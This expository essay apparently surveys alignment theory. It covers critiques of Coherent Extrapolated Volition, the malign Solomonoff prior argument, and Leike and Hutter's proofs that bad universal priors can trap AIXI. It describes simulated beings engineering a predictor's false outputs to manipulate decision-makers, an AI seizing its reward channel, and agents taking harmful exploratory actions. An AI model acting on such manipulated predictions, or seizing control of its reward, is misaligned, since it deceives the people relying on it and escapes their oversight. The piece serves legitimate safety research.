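Some of Yudkowsky's replies were more specific. On the amnesia objection, he said that an AI could compare models of many lives without forgetting any of them. He also denied that living a life gives a person authority over its value. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, he said, but that is no reason to give him heroin. He suggested that the wish to die comes from the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses counting 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. An advisor with consistent preferences would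 not see ordinary life as a loss, and could still predict how much the person would enjoy improvements. Another reader argued that an advisor who found human life so poor would recommend raising the person to the advisor's level instead of death.

Several readers complained that Sobel treats the advisor as a human being who can go mad or despair. They have a point, since an AI need not extrapolate by putting a simulated human through thousands of lives. But we are supposed to accept CEV's output because it is our own wish, and this reason gets weaker as the advisor becomes less like a person. These readers don't answer Rosati's question about why someone should care what such an advisor wants.

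### When intuitions conflict

A thought experiment about a goal usually ends with an intuition that the imagined result is wrong. That intuition is weaker evidence against CEV, because CEV is meant to correct mistaken intuitions. Yudkowsky imagined an American of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and they would have been wrong. He concluded that something about any really good future would horrify us. If the extrapolated Fred recommends something appalling, we can't tell from the thought experiment alone whether the extrapolation has failed or the present Fred has a moral blind spot.

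Infants are a hard case because if an AI extrapolated only what a six-month-old wants, the result might never resemble a human adult. Yudkowsky thought that allowing this would be "following philosophy off a cliff", but he imagined a later civilization that found it perfectly acceptable. Both reactions are understandable, and imagining the case in more detail does not show which is right. Yudkowsky also discouraged arguments about what CEV would produce. Anyone who wanted to have one on his mailing list first had to donate to his institute, at $10 for 48 hours, although people could point out problems for free.

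One partial remedy was a Last Judge, a single broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would still rely on the same fallible intuitions, but the yes-or-no format limits their influence.

### Combining people, and what changed

The step that combines people has proved easier to criticize, because critics can work through its rules to a result. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, points out that ideal-advisor theories in ethics face the same step if fully idealized advisors can still disagree. Yudkowsky considered a case in which 80 percent of humanity remain selfish after extrapolation and vote to let anyone create and torture artificial minds, which he called a real possibility. In 2004 he refused to build in protections against it, because they would add errors and impose the programmers' own views. The programmers could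 only refuse to go ahead, and perhaps try a different starting point.

Arbital describes a more definite repair. The AI extrapolates everyone, and then extrapolated versions of the project's contributors accept or reject the result but can't edit it. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky told a critic in the comments that he had added a section on this problem, but doubted that it would satisfy the critic, who had objected to the choice of whom to count and how much weight to give them.

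The clearest success for the method concerns the parliament. Bostrom's original version needs a rule for what happens if bargaining fails, and the rule was that each member has a random chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg considered a population in which 1 percent sincerely want to create hell for everyone else. Suppose hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and score heaven +1, hell −100 and nothing at all 0. If bargaining fails, and everyone else would choose heaven for all, an ordinary person can expect

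$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is worse than nothing, so ordinary people would do better to give the 1 percent all the world's resources in exchange for not creating hell. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon the random-dictator rule. He also wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

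Cederborg's case meets the test for an exposed flaw, and conflicting intuitions do not weaken it. The bargaining rule is explicit, the result follows by arithmetic, and hardly anyone would defend handing the future to people who want to torture everybody else. The case refutes one rule for combining people's volitions, and parliaments that use other rules may not have the same flaw.

The philosophers' objections to idealizing a person have had less visible effect. They led Muehlhauser and Williamson to propose a parliament within each person, and Yudkowsky called Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered for handling many voices. CEV still kept its basic form, but its place in the plan changed. Arbital describes it as a goal for perhaps a second advanced AI, after a first one has done some limited task that removes the immediate danger. The main reasons it gives are practical: an AI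 with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe, the goal refers to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" seems to depend on human values that somebody would first have to teach the machine.

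## A thought experiment about an idealized predictor: the malign prior argument

The malign prior argument ends in a comparison between the lengths of computer programs, rather than in the conflicting moral intuitions that thought experiments about CEV tend to produce. The comparison has a correct answer, although nobody has managed to work it out.

Paul Christiano, who had earlier proposed defining an AI's goal by what a simulated person would decide, made the argument in a 2016 blog post about the Solomonoff prior, whose predictions come mostly from short programs. He argued that if anyone used this prior to make an important decision, intelligent beings simulated inside some of those programs might control the predictions. Researchers call a prior with this property malign. Much of the later discussion starts from Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which gives a fuller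 version of the argument.

### From short programs to false predictions

1. A very short program can simulate an entire universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, takes only a few bytes. The prior penalizes length but not running time, so the simulation can go on for as long as it likes.
2. Some of these universes eventually contain intelligent beings, who spread and gain control of much of what is around them.
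3. Beings who discover that their universe has simple laws can infer that programs simulating it have a lot of weight in the Solomonoff prior. What they do therefore affects the predictions of anyone who uses that prior.
4. Some of them want to use this influence, because the people relying on the predictions control resources in another universe.
5. They work out which parts of their own universe a short program would be likely to read its output from, such as a cell that was switched on at the start. There they write the data that the user of the prior is observing.
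6. Their program predicts the user's data correctly, so it keeps its weight while worse programs drop out.
7. When the user faces a decision that the beings care about, they write something false that leads the user to do what they want.

Nobody has to run any of these programs, because the prior is a mathematical object. Anyone who tries to estimate its predictions has to estimate what the beings would do.

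Xu illustrates the first step with an imaginary programming language in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to call the built-in command that runs ordinary Python and write the rest in Python. If the clumsy language had a safety feature that Python lacks, these shortest programs would bypass it. In the same way, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate that person's room, the Earth, or our whole universe from the beginning. It might also simulate a different and simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

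One natural objection is that a program that outputs the truth until some date and then a lie must be longer than one that always outputs the truth. Xu replies that the program contains the laws of a universe, and the lie follows from what the inhabitants want, so the program needs no extra instruction to produce it.

### The proposals at risk

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a simple proposal, offered as a demonstration rather than as the best way to use a predictor. A person thinks for a year in a sealed room, and the operators then feed the person's conclusions to an ideal predictor. The operators can get those conclusions immediately by asking the predictor at the start what it will receive. If the malign prior argument is right, the proposal fails because the operators may get an answer written by somebody in another universe.

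Christiano's own formalization of indirect normativity has a similar weakness, because it searches for the simplest model that fits the recorded data about a person's brain. That model might contain beings who imitate the person until it is time to choose the AI's goal. Xu considers a desperate plan to use the Solomonoff prior to construct a goal that would control the whole future, and expects the result to represent the values of some simulated universe. Leake had a similar worry about forged answers in QACI. AIXI is also vulnerable because it plans with the hypotheses in the Solomonoff prior. A comment about simulated aliens won a prize in a 2019 contest to find flaws in a design for a boxed agent.

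Christiano also applied roughly the same argument to neural networks, since training a network implicitly favours some patterns over others. The neural network version would matter much more in practice, but it is harder to assess because nobody has a formula for what a large network's training favours, as they do for the Solomonoff prior.

### How many bits the beings need

Suppose the shortest honest program that fits the data is $N$ bits long. The rival program needs $u$ bits to specify its universe and $c$ bits to specify where in that universe to read the output. It needs another $d$ bits to cover the beings' choices, including their choice to imitate this data and not somebody else's. Both programs have predicted everything correctly so far, so the odds in favour of the rival are

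$$\frac{2^{-(u+c+d)}}{2^{-N}} = 2^{\,N-(u+c+d)}$$

For example, let $N = 200$, $u = 40$, $c = 60$ and $d = 80$. The rival is 20 bits shorter, so the odds are about a million to one in its favour. If specifying where to read the output takes 100 bits instead of 60, the odds are about a million to one against the rival. Those 40 extra bits are about what a computer uses to store a five-letter word, so rough estimates of program length cannot settle the argument unless the gap is very large.

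Xu thinks the gap is large. He estimates that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a method of reading the output might together take 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The observations that show someone is making an important decision with the Solomonoff prior might contain a megabyte of information. But the beings have to reproduce those same observations, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. As Xu says elsewhere, their program only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

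The beings can only have an advantage if they can leave out something that the honest program must specify. An honest program that simulates our universe must pick out one camera from all the places in it. The beings can ignore every place where nobody is using the prior to make decisions, and every user whose version of the prior gives the beings' own universe little weight. Xu guesses that the second restriction leaves between one in a million and one in a billion universes, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that considering only important decisions saves another 10.

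Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, disputed this about five years after Christiano's post, in *Response to What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* Cohen pointed out that a program could save as many bits without containing any beings. It could search through universes for data that matter to people using the prior and output those data without manipulating them. In a long exchange with Christiano, Cohen estimated how many bits each step would take.

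| What the program needs | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings arise | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly where the program reads its output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate data that matter to users of the prior | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| *Alternative:* a direct search for such data, with no beings | 30 | 18–100 |

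The best guesses for the beings add up to 96 bits, against 30 for the direct search, which makes the honest program more likely by a factor of $2^{66}$, or about 70 billion billion. But with the lowest figure for every step involving the beings and the highest for the direct search, the beings' total is 53 bits lower, and the honest program is less likely by a factor of $2^{53}$. Cohen's table, the most explicit estimate in the debate, is therefore compatible with near certainty in either direction.

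Christiano replied that Cohen had made the comparison unfair by requiring the beings to guess. A program could instead scan universes for whatever conspicuous signal a civilization could most easily build. Christiano thought such a signal would almost certainly be easier to specify than "data that matter to users of the prior". Cohen tentatively put the two within 8 to 15 bits of each other and lowered the third estimate in the table to 25. Christiano also noted that the fourth and fifth estimates together imply that only one civilization in a million would try this, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

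### Writing on a tape that nobody inside can see

Cohen's more fundamental objection was to step 5. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can calculate on one set of tapes, the work tapes, and print its results on a separate output tape. Beings who live on the work tapes can never observe the output tape. For any machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine prints a 0 in the same situation. Cohen concluded that the beings cannot know how their actions affect the output, however intelligent they are.

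Christiano answered that the honest program has the same problem, since a camera on Earth is also an arbitrary object, and its makers knew nothing about how a Turing machine might read it. He added that beings who are trying to be read can send the same message through many channels at once and ignore the channels they can't control. Cohen later accepted that if such beings write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, that string becomes more likely to appear in the output, but he still thought their control would be very imprecise.

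This exchange narrowed the disagreement. The beings can succeed without knowing how the output works, as long as they make some output rules produce the right data and those rules are together more probable than the ones that happen to read the camera. Christiano thought that this comparison overwhelmingly favoured the beings, and that the main uncertainty was whether any advanced civilization would be motivated to try (step 4).

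A civilization would have little reason to try to influence the prior's predictions if its choices had no connection with what the user of the prior believes about it. Christiano acknowledged that the whole argument breaks down if nobody reasons as though such a connection exists. The resources needed are a smaller obstacle, because a civilization could make the attempt with a probability of 1 percent, which would reduce its weight in the prior by only about 7 bits. Rival civilizations might cancel each other out, but Xu suggests that a hundred of them could share the influence by each acting with a probability of 1 percent.

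### Predicting an uncomputable predictor

In 2024, the writer nostalgebraist raised a different problem with step 5. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable and the beings live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate what the prior predicts or simulate a universe in which somebody does. They could simulate a universe whose inhabitants use a computable approximation, but then they would be studying the approximation while their actions would influence the ideal prior.

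Sensible people would also choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to predict one camera is extremely slow. So the beings wouldn't understand any predictor that they could influence. If the approximation runs the beings' own program, timing would also be a problem. Their simulation of themselves would always run slower than they do, so by the time they found the moment when the program read their output, it would have passed.

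Defenders replied that people often influence decisions they could not reproduce. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess which signs of competence the government will look for without simulating the government or the other experts. But nostalgebraist doubted that a good approximation would behave almost like the ideal. The beings would be approximating a predictor that contains beings approximating a predictor, and small errors might grow at each level.

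One way to avoid the regress is to give every program access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. A critic pointed out that beings who look up their own future and then do the opposite would get only random noise. A defender replied that this is a special case. If the beings have $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two are consistent with the prediction, the prediction still provides 99 bits of information. Nobody in that discussion produced a model of the whole situation, so nostalgebraist can still reasonably ask for the missing step, though the objection doesn't show that the step is impossible.

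### The argument without the Solomonoff prior

David Matolcsi avoided the problem by changing the argument in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). In his version, humanity must either fight some aliens or give in to their demands, and it asks an honest, superintelligent AI which choice the president will approve of ten years later. The AI reasons that moments like this one are rare in reality but take few resources to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that the likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. They would make the president appear satisfied after a surrender, so the AI predicts that the president will approve of surrendering.

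In this version, the simulators can live in a universe like ours, as long as they run enough simulations. The argument doesn't need the Game of Life or a hidden output tape. Matolcsi treats questions about uncomputability as a distraction, because the AI only has to make reasonable guesses about who might be simulating it. The argument still needs some way of counting the real and simulated copies of the AI, and the Solomonoff prior is one way to do that in an infinite universe.

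Matolcsi's diagnosis also suggests a repair, which is to ask the AI for advice that weighs how much each decision affects, rather than for probabilities alone. Suppose there are 999 simulated copies of the AI for every real one, but the real decision affects a million times as much as each simulated one. The AI is 99.9 percent likely to be in a simulation, but the real decision still matters about a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together. An AI that took this into account would give advice suited to the real world.

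Some readers replied that the AI could not know what its simulators want, so their possible wishes should cancel out. Matolcsi answered that nearly all simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators want and then does it. Another reader, apparently Cole Wyeth, who has researched AIXI with Hutter, thought the argument too informal to trust in either version, but credited Matolcsi with making clear that it did not depend on reliable calculation.

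### How much it matters

Charlie Steiner at first suspected that the prior was mostly harmless, because the complicated worlds that somebody might want to influence far outnumber the simple worlds that could influence them. In 2022, after comparing rough estimates of the two kinds of program, Steiner concluded that the prior is malign but that this is not a big deal. A reader of Matolcsi's post drew on Steiner's comparison to argue that the effect shrinks if people can make many copies of the ideal predictor. With enough copies in our universe, a description that specifies one of them is hardly longer than a description of the universe. That would remove most of the beings' advantage, although nobody can build even one ideal predictor.

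Xu and Matolcsi also doubted that the argument has much practical importance. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a review of Xu's post. Kosoy thinks that the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI with three features:

- It prefers simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.
- It can reason well enough to work out what kinds of civilization exist in other universes.

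Kosoy's example is a godlike being whom seven wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid. Ordinary physics describes the world well but doesn't explain why the being sees it from this particular point of view. The hypothesis that the being is in a simulation aimed at it does explain this. Kosoy argues that a defence has to make the AI's hypotheses describe a world that contains the AI, rather than a stream of observations.

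### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth had objected to the argument on the ground that reasoning with the Solomonoff prior is sound, so if the prior assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, we should too, and nobody has attacked anything. In April 2025, Wyeth partly withdrew this objection in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, after talking with several researchers at a conference, including Kosoy.

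An omission from the Solomonoff prior changed Wyeth's mind. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is a physical part of it, probably a computer on an inhabited planet, but the prior doesn't include this knowledge. Under the prior, the observations could equally come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest program has to use bits to specify an inhabited planet. A program containing simulators who care only about decision makers needs no extra bits for most of this specification. The high probability that the prior assigns to being in a simulation may therefore come from a mistake that we need not share.

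Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, had made the comparison in more detail. Suppose the simulators' universe has the same physical laws $P$ as ours. Writing $K$ for the length of the shortest description, the two programs have lengths of

$$K(P)+K(\text{our starting conditions})+K(\text{our planet's location})$$

$$K(P)+K(\text{their starting conditions})+K(\text{the simulation's location})$$

The laws take the same number of bits to specify in both cases. If the other terms are also about equal, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and a trillion simulations give the simulators an advantage of about 40 bits.

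Wyeth replied that the simulators also have to specify when they will intervene. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so these moments become rare, and as time passes without an intervention, the predictor should eventually assign a low probability to one. But this might take many years, and the most important decisions could come before then.

Wyeth now considers the argument logically sound enough to take seriously, but still doubts its premises. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. This assessment seems about right, since Wyeth dropped one objection to the argument without adding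 a calculation to support it.

### Limits on length and running time

A real predictor could consider only programs below a set length that finish within a set time. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that such a predictor would be safe enough because it keeps a version of Solomonoff's guarantee. Its total error exceeds that of any program it considers by at most that program's length in bits.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the beings' program has odds of 1,000 to 1 over the honest one and then predicts the next bit wrongly with complete confidence. The predictor gives the truth a probability of about 1/1,001, which adds about 10 bits to its total error. That is well within the guarantee if the honest program is 200 bits long. The beings lose all their influence afterwards, but they may have wanted only one false prediction at the right moment.

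Time limits are a bigger problem for Christiano's original scenario. The speed prior, which Xu discusses as a possible repair, adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time. A simulation that runs for $10^{100}$ steps would be penalized by about 332 bits, far more than most of the advantages in dispute. However, an honest program that simulated our universe in full would also be penalized heavily. The commenter's main opponent pointed out that the winning program would probably be an efficient prediction method that the predictor had found by brute force, and that this method might have goals of its own. The opponent offered to pay perhaps $400 for a convincing explanation of why the error guarantee rules this out.

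So a strict time limit probably rules out civilizations that take billions of years to evolve, but a weaker worry remains about fast programs with their own aims. Matolcsi's version of the argument also still applies if the AI can reason about simulators without simulating them. Another possible repair is to use precise historical data to choose the version of the prior, so that nobody in another universe can easily predict which one we will use.

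Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives another reason for caution about computable versions of the ideal prior. That prior depends on the choice of universal machine, but its defenders say this choice matters less as data come in, because the versions converge. Neth argues that computable approximations do not always converge. If a computable predictor starts with a machine that favours manipulators, more data may not make its predictions agree with those of the others.

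### What a proof would have to show

The argument prompted the repairs above and gave researchers a reason to distrust a predictor even when its record is perfect. By the standard for an exposed flaw, it counts as a lasting dispute, a weaker result than the arithmetic showing that the random-dictator rule fails. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on LessWrong last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject since 2018. The latest, by Wyeth, is informal. Wyeth's more formal work with Hutter in 2025 concerns the related problem of agents that have to treat themselves as part of the world.

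Mathematics could probably settle two of the disputed steps. A model in which beings inside the hypotheses reliably send a chosen message to a user of the prior would answer nostalgebraist and Cohen's objection to step 5, while a proof that every such message must be noise would confirm it. The other step, the comparison of program lengths, is harder to settle. To show that the prior is malign for some set of data, supporters must find programs that together outweigh the honest ones, and prove that these programs fit the data and then mislead. Sceptics must limit the combined weight of all such programs, including ones nobody has thought of. Neither kind of proof would establish whether advanced civilizations would want to interfere, unless its model already assumed what they want.

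Any theorem would also have to specify which universal machine it is about. Sterkenburg argues that no prior is truly universal, which matters here because we can modify any universal machine so that the one-bit program "0" runs an honest model of our data, while any program beginning with "1" runs as it did before, without its first bit. The new machine is still universal, and the honest model now has a weight of one half. If "0" instead runs a program full of manipulators, they have that weight for as long as they predict correctly. The Solomonoff prior is therefore malign on some machines and harmless on others, and nobody has proved which it is on a machine chosen for ordinary reasons.

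## Proofs that an idealized agent can fail: AIXI and its prior

The choice of universal machine matters even more for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor with a bad prior still receives the data, so its bad hypotheses lose weight when they predict wrongly. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so a bad prior can keep it from trying the one experiment that would have corrected that prior. In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, AIXI's inventor, proved that this can happen to AIXI and that the theorems in AIXI's favour do not rule it out.

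### What mathematicians had proved about AIXI

Hutter showed in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) earns at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one.

AIXI also has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

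Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected reward in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_\nu$ is the weight of that environment in the universal prior. AIXI comes first because it maximizes exactly this score. Genewein and colleagues still describe its optimality this way. Other agents may do better in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward under the prior.

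Hutter had also conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero. Laurent Orseau refuted this and, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), extended the negative result to any agent of this kind with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter write in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows.

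Orseau's result left open whether AIXI succeeds at simpler tasks, such as predicting a sequence or choosing among slot machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even this isn't guaranteed without further assumptions about the universal machine. They built two priors, both universal in the technical sense that they give some weight to every environment in the class.

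### A prior that makes every action equally good

The indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary universal machine so that the first $m$ bits of every program act as a mask. In each cycle, the environment receives the agent's action unchanged if the mask bit is 0 and the opposite action if it is 1.

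Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. An agent that chooses 1 gets the reward under half of the masks, and so does an agent that chooses 0, so either action is worth 0.5. Learning doesn't help, because each cycle has its own mask bit and the agent can't predict the next one from the bits it has already worked out. The same cancellation happens in every environment, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

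This construction is rather artificial. Every program on the modified machine is longer than $m$ bits, and the proof fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

### A belief that the agent never tests

The dogmatic prior is more disturbing. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, such as always pressing the left button. Then define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ (the weighted average of all the environments) for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, this environment gives it zero reward forever. Call the environment $\nu$. The new prior is

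$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.05. (A universal prior may add up to less than 1.) As shares of the total, these are

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.909 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.091$$

Suppose the agent has pressed the left button so far and expects an average reward of more than 0.1 if it continues. Pressing the right button earns nothing if $\nu$ is true, and at most 1 if the ordinary mixture is right. So the value of pressing it is at most

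$$0.909 \times 0 + 0.091 \times 1 = 0.091$$

This is less than 0.1, so the agent presses left. Both parts of the prior predict the same observations after a left press, so the new evidence favours neither. After a million cycles the shares are still 0.909 and 0.091, and the agent presses left again, even though the right button might have given three times as much reward from the start. AIXI can stop pressing left only if it comes to expect a reward of 0.1 or less from that button, and a small enough $\varepsilon$ can make this threshold arbitrarily low.

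Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, which is worse than the 1/2 expected from random guessing but enough to keep a dogmatic AIXI following it. The threat of permanent punishment works because the agent values future rewards. If it valued only the next reward, the threat would not deter it, and AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences in that case.

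The result is stronger for agents with a finite lifetime. For any policy, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one for as long as the agent follows it. This affects the disagreement over whether AIXI would seize control of its reward channel, because it would do so under one universal prior and do nothing under another.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explained these results in 2015 using just two possible worlds, Heaven and Hell. In both, the agent gets a small reward $\varepsilon$ for as long as it outputs 0. If the programming language makes Hell more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as probable as Heaven, the agent outputs 0 forever and never finds out which world it is in. That caution would be right if the agent really faced such odds. Armstrong's example simplifies Leike and Hutter's theorem, so it isn't independent evidence, but it makes clear that the problem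 comes from the language and not from the possibility of Hell, which every universal prior has to include.

### Why the optimality theorems lost their force

AIXI is provably Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too, including one that never does anything and one that always does the opposite of AIXI. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that leads up to the first point where the two would act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the policy would and 0 forever to any other agent. The rival does worse in this environment, so it cannot be at least as good in every environment. This environment is easy to compute even if the policy is not, because its program needs only a short history and one action.

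Legg-Hutter intelligence does distinguish between policies, but the ranking depends on the choice of machine. For any given version of AIXI, intelligence can be measured with a prior that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to permanent zero reward and any other first action leads to permanent full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that if the measure stays the same and AIXI gets a dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With another choice of machine, a policy that does nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

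So AIXI is certain to be the most intelligent agent only if the judge uses the same machine as the agent, which is close to saying that AIXI is best at what it is trying to do. Twelve years after Hutter called AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, he and Leike concluded that every optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on a subjective choice, and that AIXI was a theory of intelligence relative to a machine. This is one of the clearest cases of a method exposing a flaw in a design that cannot be run, because the proposal is named, the failure is specific and the inventor retreated from his claim.

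Changing the universal machine does less harm to the Solomonoff prior's predictions than to AIXI's behavior. If the data follow a deterministic computable rule, the change alters the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, which may be enormous but is finite. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. A dogmatic AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

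### The objection that the priors are contrived

Leike and Hutter accept that both machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. That makes it difficult to dismiss these examples as irrelevant to a sensibly built AIXI, even though nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident.

One could require the machine to be close to some ordinary reference machine, meaning that a short program on each can imitate the other. This rules out the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since Leike and Hutter's machine for that prior may need $m$ extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The requirement is much less effective against the dogmatic prior, because with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the program mainly has to describe the policy and the ordinary machine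 itself, and "always press left" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter also point out that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a move being more likely when the program for imitating the next machine was shorter. If the proportion of time spent on each machine had converged, it could have measured how natural that machine is, but Müller found that no such stable distribution exists. In 2026, Sterkenburg still wrote that the choice of machine is widely seen as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory.

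Cryptographers have had a similar debate. Many of their proofs use a random oracle, an imaginary device that gives a random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if asked again. Designers prove that a system is secure when everyone has access to the oracle, then replace the oracle with an ordinary hash function, which scrambles its input by a public rule. The people who first set out this method warned that the proof did not guarantee the security of the final system. Many cryptographers still believed that such a proof ruled out structural flaws, so that an attacker would have to exploit a weakness in the hash function.

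*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) showed that this belief was false. Its simplest example is a system built around one particular hash function $f$. The system sends each message it receives to the oracle and reveals its secret key if the answer equals $f$ of that message. A random oracle would almost never give that answer, so the ideal system is secure. But if the designers replace the oracle with $f$, the system reveals its key to anyone who sends it a message.

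Picking the hash function at random during setup would avoid this particular trap, but their main construction defeats that precaution too. The attacker sends the system a description of the hash function in use, and the system checks whether the oracle's answer fits the description. Every real hash function has a short description that an attacker can send. A random oracle has none, so the resulting schemes are secure with the oracle but insecure with any real hash function.

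Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes unnatural and did not claim that any published system had the flaw. They also disagreed about what they had proved, and printed three separate conclusions:

- Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction, because someone could alter practically any secure ideal system slightly so that it had no secure implementation.
- Goldreich thought that the method could rule out some bad designs but could not support a good one, and advised researchers to leave such proofs out of their papers for the time being.
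- Halevi regarded it as a very useful engineering tool, and would rather see standards built on schemes with such a proof than on schemes without one.

Cryptographers mostly followed Halevi. *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* (2020) describes the counterexamples as contrived and the method as well accepted, and reports that systems relying on it have been in standard use for years. Koblitz and Menezes argued in *The random oracle model* (2015) that there was no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a weakness in the real system. They also gave examples of designers who avoided random oracles and whose systems ended up with weaknesses the originals did not have.

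This history gives some support to people who dismiss the dogmatic prior, but cryptographers had evidence that AIXI's defenders lack. Attackers had spent years trying to break real systems that used hash functions in place of the oracle. Nobody has run AIXI on any universal machine, so it has no record of good behaviour to weigh against the counterexample. For now, AIXI's defenders can fairly call the known bad machines strange, but they can't conclude from this that an ordinary machine is safe. Universality alone doesn't imply safety, and nobody has established which further property would.

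Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can trap Bayesian learning agents in general, not only those with AIXI's enormous class of hypotheses, if the designer is free to reweight the hypotheses. One exception is a class of environments in which no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages.

### Making the agent explore

If the agent fails because it never tries the other button, an obvious repair is to make it explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds exploration to a Bayesian agent and, unlike AIXI, achieves weak asymptotic optimality on any universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions another option, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

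However, no amount of exploration can make an agent's behaviour approach the optimum in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter proved this with an agent that can press "up" for a reward of 1/2 or "down" for nothing. If pressing down never leads to anything better, a good agent must eventually stop making long runs of down presses. Let $T$ be the time after which the agent never makes a run long enough to forgo a quarter of the value of its remaining future. A second environment is identical except that a run of that length after time $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 from then on. An agent that made such a run would forgo a quarter of the future and collect full reward for the rest, for a value of at least 3/4. The original agent never makes one, so it never discovers the higher reward and gets at most 1/2.

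The proof works for any computable way of discounting future rewards, so researchers settled for the weaker standard, which lets an agent make mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

Even the weaker standard has serious problems. No computable agent can meet it, because an environment could run a copy of the agent's program and reward every action except the one the agent is about to take. For some ways of discounting the future, no agent can meet it, computable or not. The standard also ignores permanent disasters. An agent that enters a state where every action earns nothing forever counts as optimal, because no other behaviour there would earn more. A repair that stops an agent from pressing the left button forever may also eventually require it to press a button that it has good reason to think is connected to a bomb. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory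 actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

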